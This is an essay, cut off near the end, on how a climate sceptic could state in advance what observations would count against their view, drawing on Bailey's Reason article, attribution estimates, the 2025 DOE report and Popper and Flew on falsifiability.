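# What evidence would change a sceptic's mind about human-caused warming: how to state disconfirming observations in advance, and how to recognise a position that nothing could refute

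## The question and the background needed to answer it

In April 2015 the American libertarian magazine *Reason* published an article by Ronald Bailey under the title *What Evidence Would Persuade You That Man-Made Climate Change Is Real?* The subject was human-caused warming: the claim that human activity, chiefly the emission of greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide, has caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. Bailey, a former sceptic who had changed his mind in 2005, was writing for readers many of whom still doubted it. (A sceptic, in what follows, is anyone who doubts human-caused warming or doubts that it is large. The word carries no reproach.)

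Bailey listed the observations and asked, if all of this was not enough, "what evidence would be?" Surface temperatures had risen by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s. The gap between day and night temperatures had narrowed, as climatologists had predicted, though days and nights had lately been warming at about the same rate. Spring reached the Northern Hemisphere about four days earlier than in 1980. Most of the world's 130,000 mountain glaciers were disappearing, and Arctic sea ice was losing 3.8 per cent of its extent each decade. At nearly two-thirds of some 9,000 weather stations, the wettest day of the year had become wetter since 1900, and the oceans were taking up heat.

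The article is fairer than its title might suggest. Bailey conceded that correlation is not causation and that a natural upswing in temperature might happen to coincide with the rise in carbon dioxide. Bailey concluded that the preponderance of the evidence favoured a human cause. That is the standard of proof in a civil court, and it is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Bailey, a long-standing critic of computer climate models, tried to cite only data, including some that seemed to count against that conclusion. Sea ice around Antarctica had been growing, and surface warming had slowed after 1998 to about 0.05 °C per decade, which the models had not predicted. However, Bailey also cited forecasts of when the slowdown would end.

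Bailey also insisted that the science does not dictate any particular policy. He had reason to, because people's views of the science closely match their politics, with supporters of regulation alarmed and opponents doubtful. The law professor Jonathan Adler pointed this out in *What does it take to convince libertarians and conservatives*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the article, and thought Bailey's question "worth answering". Several unconvinced writers responded to the article, as the climatologist Judith Curry noted in *What would it take to convince you about global warming?* (2015).

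### What the question asks for

Bailey's wording allows an answer as vague as "better evidence". A useful answer names an observation that somebody could make, and the person answering agrees in advance that it would count against their view. For a sceptic, this will be an observation that favours human-caused warming. It need not settle the matter alone, and it is enough if it would make the sceptic a good deal less sure.

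Stating in advance what would prove a claim wrong makes it harder to reinterpret the result later. Suppose a gardener tells the neighbours that a new fertiliser will produce bigger tomatoes. In September the tomatoes are the usual size, and the gardener explains that the summer was cold and they would have been tiny without the fertiliser. This may be true, but the gardener would also have credited the fertiliser with big tomatoes, so the harvest could not show whether it worked. Now suppose the gardener had said in May, "I'll leave one row unfed, and if the fed row doesn't give more fruit by weight, I was wrong." The cold summer is no longer an excuse, because both rows had it. An early commitment therefore also encourages people to look for a comparison that rules out the obvious excuse. The philosopher Karl Popper made the same demand of scientific theories, writing that "criteria of refutation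 have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

A *hypothesis* is a claim about the world that goes beyond what anyone has yet observed, such as the claim that the fertiliser works. A *prediction* is what we should expect to observe if the hypothesis is true, which here is a heavier crop from the fed row. Predictions can also be about the past. A prediction about temperatures in old ships' logs that nobody has opened tests a hypothesis just as well as one about future temperatures, because nobody can have fitted the hypothesis to those records.

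A *disconfirmer* is an observation that would count against a claim. For example, equal crops with and without a fertiliser would count against the claim that it increases yields. A *stated disconfirmer* is one that the person who holds the claim names in advance. A claim is *falsifiable* if it is logically incompatible with at least one possible observation. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends on its content, not on whether it is true. "No swan is black" and "no swan is bigger than an elephant" are both falsifiable, but only the first is false.

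Predictions rarely follow from a hypothesis alone. To get from "the fertiliser works" to "the fed row will weigh more", the gardener has to assume that the scales are accurate, that both rows had the same sun and that nobody took any of the fruit. Each of these is an *auxiliary assumption*, a further premise needed to make the prediction. If the fed row doesn't weigh more, the gardener can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The fertiliser might still work if, for example, the scales are inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biased observation and measurement error can yield results that merely appear to contradict a theory. Climate predictions depend on many such assumptions about thermometers, satellites, and the activity of the sun and volcanoes at the time.

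### How greenhouse gases warm the surface

The Earth's surface absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared radiation. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let infrared through. Carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour absorb part of it and send it out again in all directions, including back down. The radiation that escapes to space comes largely from high in the atmosphere, where the air is cold, and cold air radiates weakly. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which radiation escapes to a level where the air is even colder. Less energy then leaves than arrives, and the planet warms until the two are equal again.

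Carbon dioxide averaged 426.8 parts per million in 2025, 153 per cent of its 1750 level, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather and climate agency. The Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils* gives 425.6, but the difference is too small to affect any argument here. The figure was about 400 when Bailey wrote.

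Climate scientists measure the resulting push on the climate, called radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that long-lived greenhouse gases added 3.58 watts between 1750 and 2025, of which carbon dioxide supplied 2.37. Burning coal and oil also releases aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and make clouds more reflective. These offset roughly 0.96 watts, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.58. The long-term change in the sun's output contributed an estimated 0.01 watts. The planet has not yet warmed enough to balance the net push. Over 2006–2025 it gained about 1.04 watts per square metre more than it lost, compared with 0.40 over 1976–1995, and about nine-tenths of the surplus has gone into the ocean.

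### Present warming, natural variability and attribution

The usual baseline for warming is the average temperature of 1850–1900. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.43 °C above that baseline, give or take 0.13. Forster and colleagues averaged four datasets and got 1.39 °C, with the same margin. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47 °C for January to September 2026, and the agency expects 2015 to 2026 to be the twelve warmest years on record.

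These numbers also move because of *natural variability*, which means changes in climate that people do not cause. The sun brightens and dims slightly, and large volcanic eruptions cool the surface for a year or two by spreading a reflective haze. Other changes arise within the ocean and atmosphere. In an El Niño, for instance, warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific and releases heat to the air. A strong one is under way now, and Pan (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, reported a figure of 1.75 °C for October 2026 alone, from Copernicus, the European Union's climate service. That single month is not evidence of a sudden leap in the human contribution. The classical period for averaging weather into climate is thirty years, according to the glossary in the *Annex I* (2023) of the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

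Bailey warned that "explanations based on natural variability work both ways". A sceptic can attribute the long rise to a natural upswing, and a climate scientist can attribute a slow decade to a natural downswing that hides the human effect. Either could be right, and checking requires an estimate of how much each cause contributed, which is called *attribution*. ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions* distinguishes attribution, which identifies the causes of a change, from detection, which establishes that something has changed without giving a reason.

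One way to do it is to run climate models twice, first with the human and natural drivers together and then with only the sun and volcanoes, and to set both runs against the temperatures that people measured. The runs with natural drivers alone do not reproduce the warming of recent decades. Drawing on comparisons of this kind and on other evidence, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Summary for Policymakers*, put the human contribution by 2010–2019 at between 0.8 and 1.3 °C. Sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1 °C in either direction, and the internal swings of ocean and atmosphere by no more than about 0.2. Forster and colleagues have since brought the estimates up to 2025, combining three statistical methods:

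| Warming since 1850–1900, °C (range in brackets) | 2016–2025 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.26 (1.13 to 1.36) | 1.39 (1.26 to 1.52) |
| All human influence | 1.24 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.37 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Long-lived greenhouse gases | 1.52 (1.1 to 2.0) | 1.63 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Other human influence, mainly aerosols | −0.28 (−0.8 to 0.1) | −0.26 (−0.8 to 0.2) |
| Sun and volcanoes | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) |

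Greenhouse gases alone would have caused more warming than has been observed, but aerosols have cancelled some of their effect. These figures start in the nineteenth century, while human-caused warming, as defined above, concerns only the period since about 1950. The two questions are similar, though not identical, because most of the warming and most of the rise in carbon dioxide came in the later period.

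A sceptic may reasonably object that the models could understate how much the ocean can vary on its own, which would make the estimated natural share of warming too small. This objection concerns an auxiliary assumption. Two of the three methods use simulations from large climate models, while the third relies on measured warming and estimates of forcing. For 2025, all three put the warming due to human and natural drivers very close to the measured warming. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the large models, though the third method still depends on the forcing estimates being about right.

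### Climate sensitivity

Many sceptics accept that people have warmed the planet but dispute how much more warming is coming. The disagreement is largely about *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, once the ocean has had time to adjust. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* give a best estimate of 3 °C.

Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the relation is logarithmic. If S is the sensitivity, C the present concentration and C₀ the starting one, then

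eventual warming from carbon dioxide = S × log₂(C / C₀).

With C at 426.8 parts per million and C₀ at 278, the logarithm is 0.62, so the rise in carbon dioxide so far has about six-tenths of the effect of a doubling. If S is 3 °C, that rise would eventually warm the surface by about 1.9 °C if the concentration stayed at its current level. If S is 1.5 °C, the warming would be about 0.9 °C.

S can't be found simply by running the formula backwards from the warming so far, because the ocean is still catching up, other gases have added to the warming, and nobody knows exactly how much of it aerosols have hidden. The more they have hidden, the higher the sensitivity. This is partly why estimates have been slow to converge. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) recounts that the Charney Report, an early American assessment, gave a likely range of 1.5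 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and that the IPCC's current one is 2.5 to 4 °C. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) says the range has not narrowed significantly. That seems a little harsh, because the range is half as wide as it was, and the low end, where most sceptics who dispute the size of the warming would place themselves, has risen by 1 °C.

Researchers often use a second measure, the transient climate response, for warming over the coming decades. It is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled in a simulation that raises it by 1 per cent a year, which takes about seventy years. It is smaller than the eventual warming because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point.

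### A question for both sides

We can also ask climate scientists Bailey's question, namely what they would have to observe to give up the claim that people caused most of the recent warming. They face the same temptation to explain things afterwards. Bailey remarked that climate researchers often attribute trends they do not understand to internal variability, and gave the growth of Antarctic sea ice as an example. Six years later Allan and colleagues found no significant trend in that ice between 1979 and 2020, and gave large internal variability as part of the reason. They may be right, but this is the same kind of explanation as the gardener's cold summer. A scientist who uses it should be able to say how large a change would be too large for internal variability to explain. Asking both sides the same question does not presume that the evidence favours them equally.

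To answer the question, people first have to separate the claims, because an observation that bears on whether the planet is warming may have no bearing on why. They then need to check whether a claim rules anything out, or whether its holder has just never said what would count against it. Next, they need to choose observations that are more likely under one explanation than another, and set a threshold and a length of record before the data come in. Once the data are in, someone has to judge how much weight they deserve and, if a prediction has failed, whether to blame the hypothesis or an assumption behind it. A public promise or a bet can make it harder for people to back out of the conditions they set. Whether people do change their minds when their own condition is met is a separate and partly psychological question.

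## Separate the claims before asking what would refute them

Most of the observations on Bailey's list in Reason are evidence of warming, whatever its cause. Glaciers would melt and spring would come early whether the sun or carbon dioxide had warmed the planet. Only a few items, such as the narrowing gap between day and night temperatures, help identify the cause. A sceptic could therefore accept nearly the whole list and still reasonably doubt human-caused warming.

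### Five claims in one phrase

"Global warming is real" can mean at least five things, and different observations would count against each.

| Claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. The surface has warmed. | Rural stations, ships and satellites fail to show the rise that the main records show. |
| 2. People caused most of the warming since about 1950. | A natural driver turns out to have changed by enough, and at the right time, to explain most of the rise. |
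| 3. Climate sensitivity is high enough to matter. | The planet stops gaining heat after little further warming, although carbon dioxide stays high. |
| 4. The harm will be large. | Decades of further warming pass without the losses of crops, lives and property that forecasters expected. |
| 5. A given policy is justified. | No observation alone, though evidence that the policy is costly or ineffective would weaken the case. |

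The first claim is the easiest to check because very different instruments can test it. Someone who suspects that growing cities have raised thermometer readings can look at the satellite records, which measure the air higher up. Bailey reported that all the thermometer and satellite records showed warming of 0.46 to 0.56 °C over 35 years.

Claims 3 and 4 contain the words "matter" and "large", and no observation can count for or against them until somebody puts numbers on those words. Many sceptics dispute these two claims. The science writer Matt Ridley, in EconTalk's *Matt Ridley on Climate Change* (2015), agreed that people have made the climate warmer but thought the effect small, or even beneficial in some regions and over some range of temperatures, a position he calls "lukewarmer". More evidence that people are responsible would not change a lukewarmer's mind, because lukewarmers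 already accept that.

The claims are also more independent than they look. Rising seas would flood the same houses if the warming were natural, so claim 4 does not depend on claim 2. A sea wall might be worth building in either case, but a tax on carbon dioxide makes sense only if carbon dioxide is causing the damage. People can also change their minds about one claim at a time. The physicist Richard Muller accepted the warming first and the human cause later.

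Claim 5 differs from the others because it depends on what people value. Two people could agree on every past and future temperature and still disagree about a carbon tax, because one of them cares more about people not yet born or is more willing to run a small risk of disaster. Jerry Taylor, a libertarian who had long opposed action on climate change, came to support such a tax after 2010. He thought the science had become stronger, but in the interview that Curry quotes, the arguments that "really changed things" were about principle and risk. The first was that if you believe in property rights, a polluter may not harm a neighbour merely because the polluter gains more than the neighbour loses. The second came from the financier Bob Litterman, who pointed out that investors pay to protect themselves against unlikely but severe losses that they cannot avoid by spreading their investments.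 By that argument, it matters little whether the sceptics are right about the most likely outcome.

Curry was not persuaded. She replied that investors can lose only what they own, while nobody knows how to bound the climate risk, and that a carbon tax would not protect anyone from the worst outcomes. Neither side's argument depends on temperature measurements.

A sceptic's list of demands can mix these claims together. The Civitas Institute, a conservative group in North Carolina, published ten conditions for convincing a sceptic that "we need action". Two concern the cause of the warming, one concerns harm, and most of the rest concern policy, including a guarantee that the government would rescind any climate tax if American growth fell below 2 per cent. The tenth is an 80 per cent reduction in shrillness from the media, environmentalists and politicians. These may be reasonable terms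 for supporting a policy, but only the two about cause bear on whether humans are warming the climate.

This kind of mixing also affects what people believe. *What Would Change Conservative Minds about Climate Change?* (Taylor, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay. Everyone read the same IPCC statement about future warming and human responsibility for it, then a speech in favour of either green technology or restricting emissions. Republicans who read the technology speech were far more likely to agree that people were causing climate change. The proposed policy has no bearing on what caused the warming, so at least some of them let their opinion on question 5 influence their answer to question 2.

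### Why doubt about the whole is not doubt about each part

A claim that joins several others with "and" is called a conjunction, and it cannot be more probable than its least probable part. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that the surface has warmed. If it has, she is 90 per cent sure that people caused most of the warming. If that is also true, she gives 80 per cent to a sensitivity high enough to matter, then 60 per cent to large harm, and finally 50 per cent to the policy under discussion. Her probability for all five together is

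0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21.

She can truthfully tell a pollster that she does not believe in global warming if she takes the phrase to mean all the claims together. But her probability that the first two are both true is about 86 per cent.

Refuting one claim in a bundle refutes the bundle as a whole, but the other claims may still be true. If hurricanes don't become more frequent, someone who predicted that they would was wrong about one kind of harm. That doesn't show that the surface hasn't warmed, or that the sun warmed it.

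People who accept the whole bundle can make the opposite mistake, by letting their confidence in an early claim carry over to a later one. The IPCC has called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* notes that this does not make every impact of climate change highly certain, though some politicians and advocates talk as if it did. The IPCC's statement does not even establish claim 2, because it doesn't say how much of the warming humans caused, so the IPCC has to argue for "most" separately.

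### Tracinski's three requirements

Robert Tracinski replied to Bailey in The Federalist's *What It Would Take to Prove Global Warming*. He complained that Bailey had simply piled up facts and then asked how high the pile had to be. Tracinski argued that a proof should have to clear specific hurdles at specific stages. This is a good complaint, and close to Popper's demand that people state their criteria beforehand. It also gives readers reason to check whether Tracinski's own hurdles are specific.

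Before setting his conditions, Tracinski changes the claim. He writes that "global warming" stands for the belief that "global temperatures are rising, it's our fault, and we're all gonna die", and he attributes this usage to Bailey and Adler too. But Bailey had concluded only that warming "could be a significant issue later in this century", and Adler, in the post Tracinski was answering, had rejected most apocalyptic scenarios as unfounded or unduly speculative. Tracinski has some excuse, since Adler's headline asked whether climate change is "a problem", which brings in harm, though not catastrophe. Adding catastrophe makes the claim much less probable before anyone looks at the evidence.

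**A clear understanding of the temperature record.** Tracinski's first requirement is a record long enough to show what natural variation looks like, so that a human effect would stand out. This bears mainly on claim 2. (He also wonders whether adjustments to the record have removed the heat of cities, which bears on claim 1.) Wanting a long record is sensible, because a rise that is ordinary by past standards needs no special cause. However, he does not say how long the record must be or what it would have to show. By his count, thermometers cover 135 years of global temperature. Earlier temperatures have to be estimated from indirect evidence such as tree rings, and he dismisses the best-known attempts as "embarrassing failures". With thermometers alone, the requirement could not be met for centuries.

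Whether recent warming is unusual does not settle what caused it. An unusual warming could have a natural cause, and a warming no larger than earlier ones could still have a human cause, just as forest fires before there were people do not show that nobody lit a recent one. Researchers can also measure the sun and record volcanic eruptions directly, without first establishing how temperature behaves over a thousand years. If small changes in the sun caused large temperature swings in the past, the climate must be sensitive and would respond strongly to carbon dioxide as well, which would weaken the sceptic's case.

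A usable version might read, "If a reconstruction of the past 2,000 years, made by a method I accept now, shows no natural rise as large and as fast as the one since 1970, I will stop calling it ordinary variation." Tracinski could choose other numbers, but stating them would let others check the claim.

**A full understanding of the mechanisms** is a state of knowledge, not an observation, and no science has reached it about anything as complicated as the climate. Tracinski compares the climate to the human body, and cites official advice on salt as a consensus that came too early. But partial knowledge can settle one question while others remain open. Doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer long before they fully understood how.

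Tracinski's requirement contains a more precise argument. He says that carbon dioxide on its own is a weak greenhouse gas, and that large warming requires *feedbacks*, changes that the warming sets off and that then add to it or reduce it. He concludes that without amplifying feedbacks "there is no human-caused global warming". That conclusion is wrong. Weak feedbacks would mean a low sensitivity, which would count against claim 3, but even at a sensitivity of 1.5 °C, the low figure Bailey mentioned, the rise in carbon dioxide so far would eventually cause the 0.9 °C of warming worked out earlier.

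Feedbacks are also observable. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and Bailey had cited two studies of this effect. The first used satellite data to show that the atmosphere grew moister between 1982 and 2004, as climatologists had predicted. The second confirmed the finding and attributed most of the increase to human-caused warming. Tracinski calls the feedbacks "dubious, unproven assumptions" without mentioning either study. He has a better case on clouds, which might dampen the warming, and he could have asked for measurements of how they respond as the surface warms.

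**Models with a long record of accurate forecasts.** This is close to a stated disconfirmer, because anybody can compare a forecast with what happened. By Tracinski's own account it concerns how big the effect will be, so it bears on claims 3 and 4. The demand could be met, and he gives a waiting time of 20 or 30 years. But he does not say how near a forecast must come to count as accurate, so after 30 years he and a climate scientist could look at the same graph and both claim to be right. A failed forecast also would not show that the warming was natural. If a model predicts twice the warming that occurs, people may still have caused all the warming there was.

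Tracinski demands all three, which is harder to satisfy than any one of them, but meeting them would still not establish the claim he started with. He presents them as the stages needed to show that people are raising temperatures, "never mind" the more dubious idea that this will be catastrophic. Yet he ends by saying that he knows exactly what would convince him of catastrophic warming. Apart from remarking that predictions of more hurricanes had failed, he doesn't say what evidence of catastrophe he would accept.

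### What five prominent sceptics granted in 2025

Ten years later the United States government published a much more careful statement of the sceptics' case. Energy secretary Chris Wright had asked five researchers to review the science: climatologists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, physicist Steven Koonin and economist Ross McKitrick. Their report appeared on 29 July 2025, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding. This is the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and it is the legal basis for regulating them. Spencer (2025) writes in *The DOE Scientific Report Underpinning the EPA's Decision to Reconsider the 2009* that the five researchers had full autonomy and did not know what the agency would do.

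In one of the chapter summaries that Legates and Lewis (2025) reproduce in *CEI Comments on Department of Energy Climate Science Report*, the report's five authors accept that human emissions of carbon dioxide change the atmosphere's energy balance and so add to natural variability. They think that some of the heat of growing cities remains in the land temperature record, which would make the warming a little smaller than it appears, but they do not deny that the warming happened. Wright's foreword, which Curry (2025) quotes at length in *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE*, includes the sentence "Climate change is real, and it deserves attention."

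They doubt the second claim but are not definite about it. In the draft of 15 July that Koonin (2025) sent to the co-authors in *Responses to DOE reviewers*, they object that the IPCC has underrated natural causes. Estimates of how much the sun's output has varied disagree, and they complain that the IPCC's attribution studies used a dataset built from two low ones. They also cite studies that attribute 40 per cent or more of the warming in the second half of the twentieth century to swings within the ocean and atmosphere, though 40 per cent, taken at face value, would still leave 60 per cent to human causes. McKitrick criticises the statistics, but they write that McKitrick's analyses "do not falsify" the IPCC's results, only challenge the grounds for believing them. In their summary they write only that the sun's part in late twentieth-century warming "might be underestimated".

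Their point that the IPCC expressed less confidence in 2021 than in 2013 is easy to misread. In 2013 the panel called it "extremely likely" that people had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. In 2021 it gave a range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C for the human contribution since the nineteenth century and called this "likely". The later statement is more specific, and a specific claim is less probable than a vague one on the same evidence, just as "she is between 41 and 43" is less certain than "she is over 30". The change from "extremely likely" to "likely" therefore doesn't show that the IPCC had become less sure that people caused most of the warming.

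The disagreement about sensitivity is fairly narrow. The draft gives a range of 1.8 to 2.7 °C from studies based on data, which slightly overlaps the IPCC's range of 2.5 to 4 °C. At the 2025 level of carbon dioxide, the formula from the previous section converts the draft's range into an eventual warming of about 1.1 to 1.7 °C from the carbon dioxide already added. Measured warming in 2025 was about 1.4 °C. The comparison is rough, because the ocean delays warming and other gases and aerosols also affect temperature. Still, anyone who accepts these figures will find it hard to maintain that carbon dioxide has played only a minor part. The draft also cites studies in which the sun explains more than 70 per cent of temperature variability since preindustrial times. A sceptic would have trouble accepting both those studies and the draft's sensitivity range.

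Most of the dispute is over claims 4 and 5. The authors argue that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend, that extra carbon dioxide helps crops, and that warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The Department of Energy emphasised these conclusions when it summarised the report on its web page *Climate*, along with the finding that American policy would have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate. That finding could be correct even if the IPCC is right about everything else, because it concerns how much one country can achieve.

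Climate scientists responded quickly to the DOE report. More than 85 of them contributed to a review of about 450 pages, according to Kaplan (2025), in *Pamela McElwee and Robert Kopp*. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025), says that the evidence "for human-caused climate change and the dangers it poses" had grown stronger since 2009, and that the DOE report's five authors had failed to represent this. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, consulted dozens of scientists and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the report. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, replied that she had seen a lot of "whining and posturing" and very little serious criticism. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *Science is Not Team Sport*, thought the report and the review together showed how not to do a scientific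 assessment.

Dessler and Kopp's sentence joins claim 2 to claim 4. The five authors had disputed claim 2 only cautiously and claim 4 at length, so stronger evidence that people caused the warming would not answer most of what they wrote. Carbon Brief's total has a similar limitation. A hundred errors would seriously damage the authors' reliability, but the errors have to be sorted by claim to see how they affect the argument, because an error about hurricanes and an error about the sun bear on different claims.

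### "Not proven" and "natural"

Sceptics can reject claim 2 by withholding belief or by proposing another cause. Writers for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, withhold belief. They conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether people, nature or both produced the warming of the industrial era. Other sceptics attribute the warming to the sun or the ocean, and they take on the burden of defending that claim.

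Only the second position makes predictions. If the sun caused most of the recent warming, its output should have risen in the right decades, and the warming should have faded some time after the output fell. The draft that Koonin sent round describes high solar activity from 1959 into the 1990s, followed by a decline early in this century. The surface has kept warming. A defender of the solar explanation might reply that the climate responds slowly, or that the sun also acts on clouds through cosmic rays. (The draft lists several such indirect effects as uncertain and debated.) Either reply could be true, but the defender would then need to say how long the delay is or what the clouds should have done.

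The ocean-cycle explanation also implies a testable prediction. The draft describes natural oscillations lasting 60 to 80 years, and dates the start of the latest warm phase in the Pacific to 1976–77. An upswing takes about half a cycle, so this one should have begun to reverse by about 2017. If it caused most of the warming, temperatures should have fallen since. But according to the WMO, 2015 to 2025 were the eleven warmest years on record.

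None of this applies to the people at Heritage, who predicted nothing. Withholding belief is a respectable position when the evidence is thin, and criticism of the IPCC's methods can support it. But such criticism is not evidence that the sun caused the warming. If McKitrick is right about the statistics, we know less than the IPCC thought about both the human and the natural share. A sceptic who argues that the human cause is unproven and then concludes that the warming is natural has given no evidence for a natural cause.

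Climate scientists can also skip a step when they attribute warming to people. The IPCC explained in 2007 that attribution means showing that the warming fits the expected human effect and is "not consistent with alternative, physically plausible explanations". This works only if the explanations considered include the true one and researchers have estimated each of them properly. A sceptic who suspects that researchers have missed something can help by naming it and giving its size and date, so that they can check.

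## Tell a claim nothing could refute from one held without stated conditions

One sceptic says that an undiscovered natural cycle has caused the warming, but gives neither its length nor its strength. Another says that the sun has caused it, but can't think of anything when a friend asks what would change her mind. Neither has named an observation that would count against their claim, but only the first claim is impossible to refute. A cycle of unspecified length and strength would fit any temperature record, whereas decades of satellite measurements of the sun's output could show the second claim to be false.

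People on both sides of the climate dispute confuse a claim that nothing could refute with one whose holder hasn't said what would refute it, usually to their opponents' disadvantage. "You can't tell me what would change your mind, so your view is unscientific" is a bad argument, because a person's inability to name such evidence doesn't show that the view itself is unscientific.

### Popper's two demands

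In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957), Karl Popper made one demand of theories and another of the people who hold them. He gave it as a lecture in 1953, and it became the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations*.

Popper's requirement that a scientific theory be falsifiable is a logical one. A good theory, he wrote, "forbids certain things to happen". Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly out of place. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during the 1919 eclipse and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. Popper thought that finding the stars in their usual places would have refuted the theory.

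Popper contrasted this with the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt the rescue. A follower of Freud could just as easily explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict either theory. Admirers of the theories saw this as a strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness, because a theory that would have fitted the opposite facts equally well gets no support from the facts it fits.

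In a footnote, Popper writes that real support for a theory comes only from attempts to refute it, and that before making them people must agree "which observable situations, if actually observed, mean that the theory is refuted". He then asks whether psychoanalysts had ever discussed such criteria, which is a question about the analysts rather than their theory. Oceanographers might not have discussed them either, if nobody had asked what would refute their theory of the tides, but that theory would still exclude almost any made-up tide table. The analysts' silence is therefore poor evidence that psychoanalysis excludes nothing, and Popper needed his example of the drowning child to show that it does.

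A person can also state in advance what would make them give up a theory, even when nothing could refute it. A man might promise to give up astrology if next week's horoscope turns out wrong. But if the prediction is "a change in an important relationship", nothing that happens could show it was wrong.

Popper thought untestable ideas could still be meaningful and valuable. He considered much of what Freud and Adler said important, and he thought nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths and become testable later. He also held that testability comes in degrees. A prediction that the surface will be 0.6 to 0.8 °C warmer in the 2040s than in the 2010s rules out far more outcomes than a prediction that it will be warmer, so whoever makes it deserves more credit if it comes true.

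### A gardener, some dons and a stranger

In an argument about God, philosophers explored the difference between a claim and the way somebody holds it. Antony Flew published a few pages in an Oxford undergraduate journal in 1950. He hoped to rescue discussions of religion that had become sterile, as he recalled in *Theology & Falsification: A Golden Jubilee Celebration* (Flew, 2000). The philosopher R. M. Hare and the theologian Basil Mitchell replied, and *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) reprints all three contributions.

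In Flew's story, two explorers find a clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one thinks a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The first explorer now says the gardener is also intangible, scentless and silent. The other asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

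Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite. Whatever would count against an assertion is part of what the opposite means, so if nothing would count against it, the speaker has denied nothing and therefore asserted nothing. Flew had in mind believers who say that God loves us as a father loves his children and who, when a child is dying of cancer, explain that God's love is not merely human love. He ended by asking them "what would have to occur or to have occurred" to disprove God's love or existence, the same question Bailey asked 65 years later.

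The explorer's claim changes during the story. "A gardener tends this plot", in the ordinary sense of "gardener", rules out a good deal, and a few nights of watching gave evidence against it. His final claim rules out nothing, and Flew is right to ask what is left of it. But Flew tests a claim by asking what the speaker would count as evidence against it, and a speaker can be stubborn about a claim that rules out plenty.

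Law (2023) objects to Flew's test in *Antony Flew on Religious Language*. Some creationists believe that the universe is about 6,000 years old and will not give this up whatever the evidence. By Flew's test they have said nothing. But they have obviously said something, and it is false, because light from the Andromeda galaxy has taken some two million years to get here. According to Law, the fault is in how they defend the theory, for example by saying that Noah's flood buried the fossils in the order in which geologists find them.

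Hare conceded Flew's point but tried to show that it mattered less than Flew thought. He imagined a lunatic convinced that all dons (Oxford academics) want to murder him. Friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, and he attributes their friendliness to "diabolical cunning". Hare called such an outlook a *blik*. On his account, a blik asserts nothing, because it is compatible with anything that might happen, but which blik you have matters a great deal. Hare himself had a blik about steel. He trusted his car's steering, and no number of safe arrivals would have proved him right to someone with the opposite blik.

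Flew, in *Flew's Response to Hare*, answered that believers intend their words as assertions and rely on them as such. A person who takes comfort from God's love but asserts nothing by the phrase is like a man who tries to clear his overdraft with a cheque drawn on the same account. The theologian John Hick, whom Law cites, objected more simply that we call the lunatic's belief absurd because we have good grounds for thinking that dons are harmless, so evidence does bear on the belief and it isn't a blik.

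Hick's objection applies to many climate beliefs that look like bliks. "Scientists invented the warming to get grants" is a claim about what certain people did, so old logbooks, private letters and thermometer records kept by people who never had a grant would bear on it. That holds even when the person making the claim dismisses every inquiry as part of the plot, which can make it seem impossible to refute.

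Mitchell's story is closer to how most people hold their opinions about the climate. In an occupied country, a partisan in the resistance meets a Stranger who says he secretly commands it and asks to be trusted whatever happens. They talk all night, and the partisan is convinced. Afterwards the Stranger sometimes helps the resistance and sometimes appears in police uniform, handing patriots over to the occupiers. The partisan still says, "He is on our side." When his friends ask what the Stranger would have to do to prove him wrong, he refuses to answer.

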